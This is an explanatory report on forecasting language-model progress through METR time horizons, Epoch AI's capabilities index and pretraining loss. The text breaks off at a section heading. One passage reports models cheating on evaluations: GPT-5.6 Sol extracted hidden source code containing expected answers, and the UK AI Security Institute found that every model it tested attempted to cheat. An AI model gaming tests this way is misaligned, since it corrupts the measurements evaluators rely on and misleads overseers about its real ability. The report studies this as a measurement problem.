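# Will language models improve as much in the next 18 months as in the last 18, and what would follow if they did?

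## What the question asks, and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model is built around a neural network, a structure of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which predicts the next small chunk of text from the text so far. By repeating this prediction, the model produces an answer, an essay or a working program. The strongest models come from a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

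Language models gained a great deal of ability between June 2025 and December 2026. The question is whether they will gain as much again in the 18 months to June 2028. Answering it requires some understanding of how developers make the models and how people measure their ability.

### How developers make a language model

The first stage of training is pretraining, which 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, describes as a loop. The network receives a piece of data and makes a prediction, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make it more accurate. The loop repeats over trillions of pieces of data. Nobody writes rules about grammar or physics into the network, so any knowledge the model has of either developed because it helped with prediction. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI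 scientist at Meta, said he thought no text could teach a model, for example, that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March, handled that example easily.

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not useful. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. At first, the scores came mostly from people judging which answers were helpful. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used problems with checkable answers. For example, they give the model a maths puzzle, let it write out its working, compare its answer with the known solution, and reinforce working that led to the right answer.

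A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024. It scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. GPT-4 had scored only slightly better than guessing.

How much each stage contributes is still debated. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and everything later as a way of drawing them out. He calls this view simplified and concedes that written-out reasoning drastically raises capability without improving the pretraining measure at all. Progress can therefore come from either stage, and one can speed up without the other.

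An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and some form of memory. The user sets a goal, and the model plans, uses a tool, reads the result, revises the plan and repeats these steps until it finishes or gives up. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop.

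Small errors ruin long jobs, which is why agents were disappointing for a while and then improved suddenly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job about 82% of the time.

### How researchers measure the models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) put the best score at about 25%, up from about 10% at the start of that year. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated even Tier 4, the hardest set, by September 2026. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

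Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare one period with another. Once the best score on a test has risen from 25% to nearly 100%, it can't rise that much again, however good the next models are. Researchers respond by writing a harder test. But as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) pointed out, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both.

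Two common ways round this are to combine many benchmarks statistically into a single index, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, and to grade tasks by how long they take people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at the evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. They estimated it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, though some readers mistake it for how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

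### Two windows of 18 months

The baseline is the 18 months from June 2025 to December 2026, and the forecast covers the 18 months from December 2026 to June 2028.

At the start of the previous 18-month window, the longest measured time horizon was between the 50 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two hours and 17 minutes that METR gives for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. At its end, the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can state their horizons precisely, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and frontier models had passed that mark by September 2026.

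A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not it is on sale. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and examined systems including three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A comparison of products may therefore start and end with different models than a comparison of the best models in existence.

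Eighteen months is long enough to include several generations of models, so one good or bad release does not decide the answer. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and April 2026. Most training courses, lawsuits and laws take longer than 18 months from start to finish, so many decisions that people make in December 2026 will take effect when people are using models that do not exist yet.

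In early 2025 Epoch AI made a similar comparison, between the progress it expected by the end of that year and all the progress since GPT-4, released nearly two years earlier. It measured progress by two inputs, training computation and better methods. If better methods double efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in training computation is worth about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months of better methods still to come by December gave a total of more than two years. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it leaves open how much the extra inputs would improve the models, which depends on what one counts as a gain.

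### Three meanings of "match"

The next 18 months could match the last 18 by adding the same number of points on an index, by including the same number of doublings, or by making the same practical difference to people who use the models. Progress could match on one of these measures and differ greatly on another.

Suppose a hypothetical model line's time horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours over 18 months. That is three doublings (log₂(8/1) = 3), or one every six months. Improving as much in the next 18 months could mean doubling three more times, to 64 hours, or adding another 7 hours, to reach 15.

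If the horizon kept doubling every six months, it would pass the 15-hour target after about five and a half months but take the full 18 months to reach the 64-hour target. Looking at the same models, a forecaster who measures improvement in added hours could therefore say within the first half-year that it had matched the last 18 months, while one who counts doublings would still be waiting.

An index can't settle which of them is right, because its builder has to choose how to space the points. An equal gain in points means 64 hours if each doubling of the time horizon adds the same number of points, and 15 hours if each extra hour does. The common indices behave more like the doubling version. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for a trend, because this makes progress roughly linear, as it already is on Epoch AI's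 own index. Even so, the points have no natural size. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the spacing between other models depends on an assumed curve linking ability to test scores. We can be fairly confident that a model at 160 is better than one at 150, but much less confident that the step from 150 to 160 is "as much" as the step from 140 to 150.

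Most people who ask the question probably have practical effect in mind, which is harder still to assess. In the invented example, the first rise takes a model from a 1-hour errand to an 8-hour working day, and the second takes it to 64 hours, or eight working days. Which rise matters more depends on how much of a given job comes in self-contained pieces of those lengths, and much of it may not. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they suit a newcomer with little context, and a program can mark them. In a study listed among METR's *Notes* for March 2026, the people who maintain the software would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

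The gap between benchmark results and usefulness at work is wider when reliability matters. 80,000 Hours puts the length of task that frontier models could complete in September 2026 at over 16 hours for a 50% success rate but only about three hours for 80%, and few employers would delegate work that fails half the time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real task its models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. If he is right, task length on benchmarks could double as many times in the next 18 months as in the last 18, while progress on office work falls well short of that.

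A small measured improvement can also have a large practical effect. Errors compound over a multi-step job, so a modest gain in reliability per step can turn a useless agent into a useful one. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession, though no index had risen by a decade's worth of progress in that time. Falling prices also widen use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. For a business that could not afford the older model, the lower price may well matter more than the higher score.

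### Why the start date matters

If models improved at a constant pace over the last 18 months, they must keep up that pace to improve as much in the next 18. If the pace rose partway through, the average for the last 18 months is lower than today's pace. Models would then improve more in the next 18 months if today's pace held, and they could improve as much even if it slowed somewhat.

Suppose the pace of improvement jumped once, to r times its old level, after a fraction f of the last 18 months had passed. The next 18 months would still match the last 18 if the pace fell from today's level by a share of up to f × (1 − 1/r). If the pace doubled halfway through, it could fall by up to 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter.

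There is some evidence for a jump of this kind. METR found that since October 2025, four months into the window, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. Putting 4/18 and 1.9 into the formula gives slack of about 10%. According to thezvi's account of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, which would give slack of about 5% or 15%. These estimates assume a single jump. If the pace was still climbing in late 2026, today's pace is further above the average and the slack is larger.

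However, the finding covers only one company and relies on models the public has never used. thezvi concedes that, on released models alone, one could argue that nothing changed apart from a single leap with Claude Mythos. Epoch AI used public data up to April 2026 and found a clear acceleration on three of four measures, but tied it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A speed-up that ended before June 2025 is already part of the baseline, so it leaves no room for progress to slow and still match the last 18 months.

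On other measures, the change came later. According to the figures in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3, which arrived about eight months into the window. If those eight months are treated as flat, the formula gives slack of 8/18, so the pace of OpenAI's pretraining gains could drop by more than two-fifths and still match the last 18 months on that measure.

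The slack is still limited. If the whole field had followed the Anthropic pattern, returning to the mid-2025 pace would produce only about 59% of the previous window's gain, even though models would be improving as fast as they were when that window began.

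## Measuring capability by task length and by combined test scores

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are the two public measures that go back far enough to compare the last 18 months with earlier periods. They have different sources of error, so agreement between them is some evidence that both are right.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed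 during quality checks.

METR's staff then test the model on the same tasks. They connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results to it, and adjust the set-up using a few practice tasks. They then run the model six independent times on each task in the main suite, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check any successes that look suspicious. The process takes at least a week or two.

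Success falls as the human working time rises, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the fall:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight hours to 16.

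The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. It lies 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1). If we take 80,000 Hours' figures for the frontier in September 2026 as 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, the gap is 2.4 doublings and b is about 0.57, which is a shallow slope. The same curve would reach 90% success on tasks of a little over an hour, and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could swing the result.

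METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, as they would if b stayed the same. The choice between them therefore affects how capable a model appears much more than how fast models appear to improve.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, so running many agents in parallel does not by itself produce a long horizon.

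### The doubling time, estimated three times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the first estimate in March 2025, finding that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, increasing the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

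Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in how much the horizon grows over 18 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(18/d), where d is the doubling time in months. That factor is about 6 for a doubling time of seven months, 18 for 4.3 months and 32 for 3.6 months.

Some of the acceleration across the three figures is probably real, since within the January data the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later: 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. (Doubling every 89 days for 18 months would give a factor of more than 70, so a projection depends heavily on the starting date chosen.) But some of it comes from changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one 131, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. On the new suite, the estimated task lengths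 for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed.

The drop in doubling time from 131 days to about 110 in November is proportionally smaller than the January drop, which was largely due to new tasks. The November figure also falls within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days, which is meant to cover what an entirely new set of tasks would give. Over 18 months, that interval corresponds to growth of about 11-fold to 35-fold. The 18-fold and 32-fold figures are therefore best treated as two estimates of the same trend, and the difference between them is weak evidence that the trend steepened during 2026.

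METR also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR sees no case for an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve also looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit so far is weak evidence against growth levelling off soon.

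### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at the January rate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

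The interval is wide because the task suite is saturated. To find the point where success drops to one half, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed too few to show where its limit lay. METR had added long tasks partly to fix this. For Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, the additions lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but for Opus 4.6 it rose again to 5.5 times. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR's tests then put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what the suite could measure.

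Long tasks are also expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had measured people's working times on only five and estimated the rest. Errors in the times for long tasks alone would distort the growth rate, because the horizons of recent models depend mainly on long tasks and those of older models on short ones. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the trend could include a doubling that never happened. If the times for all tasks were double the true times, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

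In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls METR's sample of human testers exceedingly small and biased, and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also lists differences between the tasks and real ones that METR's researchers had themselves pointed out. For example, no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake. These differences matter less when comparing one 18-month period with another, provided they distort both in the same way. But the comparison is less reliable if models have been improving quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on untidy ones.

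Another problem is that models cheat. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, recounts METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in July 2026. Among other things, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, about 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

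Both obvious ways to handle runs in which a model cheated can bias the result. Marking the run as failed can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the run out overstates its ability if models cheat mostly on tasks that are beyond them. The difference between 11.3 hours and 270 is more than four and a half doublings, while the January trend predicts only 4.2 in 18 months, so the choice of how to treat one model's cheating can change the result by more than the gain being measured. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

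### Tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update tried to deal with some of this by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some more open-ended ones where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

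Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This could be consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, because a design might meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR's researchers would want to run.

These results are hard to compare with a 32-fold gain, because a move from clearly below a threshold to just above it can't be expressed as a number. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

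The gap may exist because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code or mathematics. It may take months to find out whether someone chose a good research direction, and people may still disagree about it afterwards. Time-horizon tasks come mostly from work that suits this training best, so their trend probably overstates how fast models improve elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggests this. It reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks, well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest.

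### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, from scores on 41 benchmarks. The underlying model treats a score as the result of one hidden quantity, the AI model's capability C, meeting the benchmark's difficulty D:

p = s(a(C − D)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The expected score is p, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and s is the logistic function. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

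This is the same curve that METR uses, with C in place of log₂ h and D in place of log₂ t. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do the tasks, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the models' scores.

The index can only compare models across benchmarks if some models have been tested on more than one. If the same models average 90% on an old benchmark and 40% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and the size of the gap gives an estimate of how much. A 2026 model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as a 2023 model tested only on the old one. The index can therefore keep measuring progress after every current model scores near 100% on a benchmark, because that benchmark still links them to earlier models.

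Test scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving a. Epoch AI therefore has to set the value of C for two models in advance.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50%, a model at 160 scores 88%, and a model at 170 scores 98%. The second ten-point step adds far fewer percentage points than the first, but each step multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 7.4. So when the ECI rises by the same amount in two periods, the odds of success on any given benchmark rise by the same factor in both.

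Equal gains on a scale may not be equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. This is a good reason to be wary of broad claims that capability is growing exponentially or that progress has stopped. It is a weaker objection to comparing two neighbouring periods on the same scale, because the units have less room to change.

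A combined score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software engineering, so which model is better depends on the work. The six-point gap between Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

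Faults in individual tests also affect an index that combines them. Notes from the Circus describes how, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then the standard coding benchmark. Its auditors had found material faults in 59.4% of the problems they examined, and every frontier model they tested could reproduce some reference solutions or problem details from memory. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July because roughly 30% of its tasks were broken too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the withdrawal. Using 41 benchmarks limits the effect of faults in any one of them, but it wouldn't help much if models had memorised answers to many of them.

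Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, but its 90% interval, from 159.3 to 165.8, overlaps almost entirely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous leader.

### Did progress speed up, and when?

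Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to the scores of the models that set a record on release, 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a single change in the slope of each trend and found that growth on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The sizes and dates differ, but both analyses place the change in 2024, well before the last 18 months began.

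Epoch AI published the most careful test in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data but predicts poorly.

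On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no acceleration, possibly because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Acceleration may also have been hard to detect, because only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models.

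The label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer, so the analysis can't show which of them was responsible. It also doesn't settle the shape of the curve, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines on any one measure. A straight line implies about the same gain in the next 18 months as in the last 18, while an accelerating curve implies a larger one.

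### The gain of the last 18 months

The table gives the best public model on each measure at three dates. The horizons for December 2023 and June 2025 come from the January 2026 suite. The last horizon is the most recent one METR listed on that suite, so it is more comparable with the other two than a figure from November's harder tasks would be.

| Measure | December 2023 | June 2025 | Latest comparable figure |
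|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | GPT-4: 3.6 minutes | o3: 2 hours (interval 1.2 to 3.4) | Claude Mythos Preview: roughly 16 hours (May 2026) |
| Epoch AI's ECI | GPT-4: 126.2 | o3-pro: 147.5 (interval 146.0 to 151.3) | GPT-6 Astra: 166 (autumn 2026) |

The measured gain on the ECI since June 2025 is about 18.5 points. This could be off by a point or so because scores shift when Epoch AI updates the index. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 when Jaeho Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra. The measurement also ends before December, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models had taken the top of the index by November. Epoch AI's trend line rises by 21 points over the full 18 months, so a reasonable estimate for the whole period is 18 to 21 points.

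The measured time horizon grew about eightfold, or three doublings, in less than a year. Nobody has a reliable figure on the same suite for the remaining months. If the horizon grew at METR's January rate throughout the full period, it reached about 36 hours by December 2026, an 18-fold gain. At the November rate, it reached about 64 hours, a 32-fold gain.

In the 18 months before June 2025 (the December 2023 column), the best ECI score rose by 21 points and the time horizon grew about 34-fold. So on public models, the last 18 months roughly matched the 18 months before them. The earlier period combined slow growth with a one-off jump from the first reasoning models, while growth in the later period was fast throughout. The next 18 months would match the last 18 on the ECI if the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, even without another jump.

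To match the last 18 months of progress on the time horizon, models would need another four or five doublings. Five doublings from 64 hours would bring the horizon to about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. METR had timed people on only five of its tasks of eight hours or more, and it could hardly pay experts to spend a year on each new task. Even if models do improve that much, METR will probably have to rely on estimates to show it.

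### Public models in 2026

The ECI data show no further speed-up in the first half of 2026. The record rose by 7.6 points from o3-pro in June 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro that December, and by 7.4 points from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, over almost the same number of days. No later model in Epoch AI's September data beat Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then set a new record of 166, almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI had drawn from the data up to June. The intervals around these scores extend two or three points each way, so they could hide a moderate speed-up, though a doubling of the pace would be easier to detect.

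The time horizon may have started growing faster. It doubled about 1.4 times in the seven months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and about 1.6 times in the next five or six months, up to Claude Mythos Preview. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to 12 hours, and METR corrected a statistical mistake between its estimates for those two Claude models. Its strictest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours, lower than the one for Opus 4.6 four months earlier. Timothy B. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact, and public measurements since then have not settled the question.

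The stronger evidence for a speed-up in 2026 comes from models the public has not used. Most of it is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines.

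## How fast base models are improving at predicting text

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Both records include unreleased models. In OpenAI's record, improvement sped up sharply in 2026.

### What pretraining loss measures

A base model is one that has finished pretraining and had no later training. To test it, developers take held-out text, meaning text they kept out of the training data, and have the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss uses only the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

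L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Suppose the text is "good morning", and a model gives "good" a probability of 1/4 and then "morning" a probability of 1/2. The loss is (1.39 + 0.69) / 2, or 1.04. If a better model gave "morning" a probability of 0.8 instead, its loss would be 0.80. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

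OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. In the first example it is 2.8, so the model's prediction was about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words.

Because almost any knowledge helps with prediction, loss can serve as a measure of underlying ability. A model can guess a closing bracket from the pattern of the text. To guess the line that fixes a bug, it needs some grasp of what the program is for. As models improve, they have already got most of the easy tokens right, so further falls in loss have to come from the hard ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

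Loss also stays useful for longer than a benchmark does. OpenAI points out that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, while the company has kept tracking loss throughout. Loss can keep falling as long as the text contains anything predictable that models still miss. It also falls gradually as a model gives the right answer more probability, whereas a multiple-choice score can jump when that probability passes the probability of a wrong answer.

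### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code. It published the results when it proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on them. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The company's models began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

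The improvement was very uneven. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The o3 figure is less than 0.01 below that of GPT-4, released two years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had reached 0.876 in February 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an OpenAI model unreleased as of November 2026 is at 0.732.

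*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for this multiple is roughly 4 to 10, and even 4 would be a large change.

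In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from the data that pretraining is still yielding gains, though someone looking only at GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 could reasonably have concluded that it had stopped. The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are weak evidence of a plateau, because they probably mean that OpenAI kept building on much the same base model while it worked on reinforcement learning.

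### Why the bend needs explaining

Researchers have long known that loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. The usual scaling law is

L = E + A/C^k

where C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and A and k are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove because the text is partly unpredictable. Nothing in the earlier part of a program settles whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum".

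Suppose, using invented numbers, that E is 0.5, k is 0.05, the loss today is 0.9 and compute grows fivefold every year. The removable part of the loss, L − E, is 0.4. Each year it is divided by 5^0.05, which reduces it by about 8%. Loss falls by 0.031 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.026 in the third. The yearly fall gets smaller because constant growth in compute removes a constant share of the removable loss, which is itself shrinking.

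The law therefore predicts that the curve will flatten, but OpenAI's curve got steeper. Under the law, loss falls at a rate of k × g × (L − E), where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute. Because k and L − E are about the same just before and just after the bend, a slope 7.1 times as steep requires g to be 7.1 times as large. If compute had been tripling every year, it would have to start growing about 2,400-fold a year. At the bottom of METR's range, it would have to grow 81-fold a year.

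No company is adding computers fast enough to increase C 81-fold a year. The C in the formula can also stand for effective compute, which counts a method that halves the computation needed for a given loss as a doubling of C. Even so, such growth is hard to believe as a lasting trend. Either OpenAI had a large one-off jump, the formula's constants changed, or the measurement is misleading.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

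A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could distort the curve. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token carries more of the uncertainty, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain the bend in the curve in 2026. But the change may have hidden some progress during the flat stretch, in which case the true change of pace is smaller than sevenfold.

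The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. This matters less because every model is tested on the same sample, so any oddities in it affect them all. Random error would scatter the points above and below a trend, so it is unlikely to have caused a fall that continued through several models in a row.

A more worrying possibility is that newer models have seen more text resembling the test. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on, and the same reasoning applies, more weakly, to recent models. If OpenAI put much more code into its training data in 2026, loss on its own code would fall faster than general ability rose. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's models did well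 only because the company's code had leaked into their training data. It does not rule out a general shift towards training on code, which Microsoft may have made too.

### What could have caused a real speed-up

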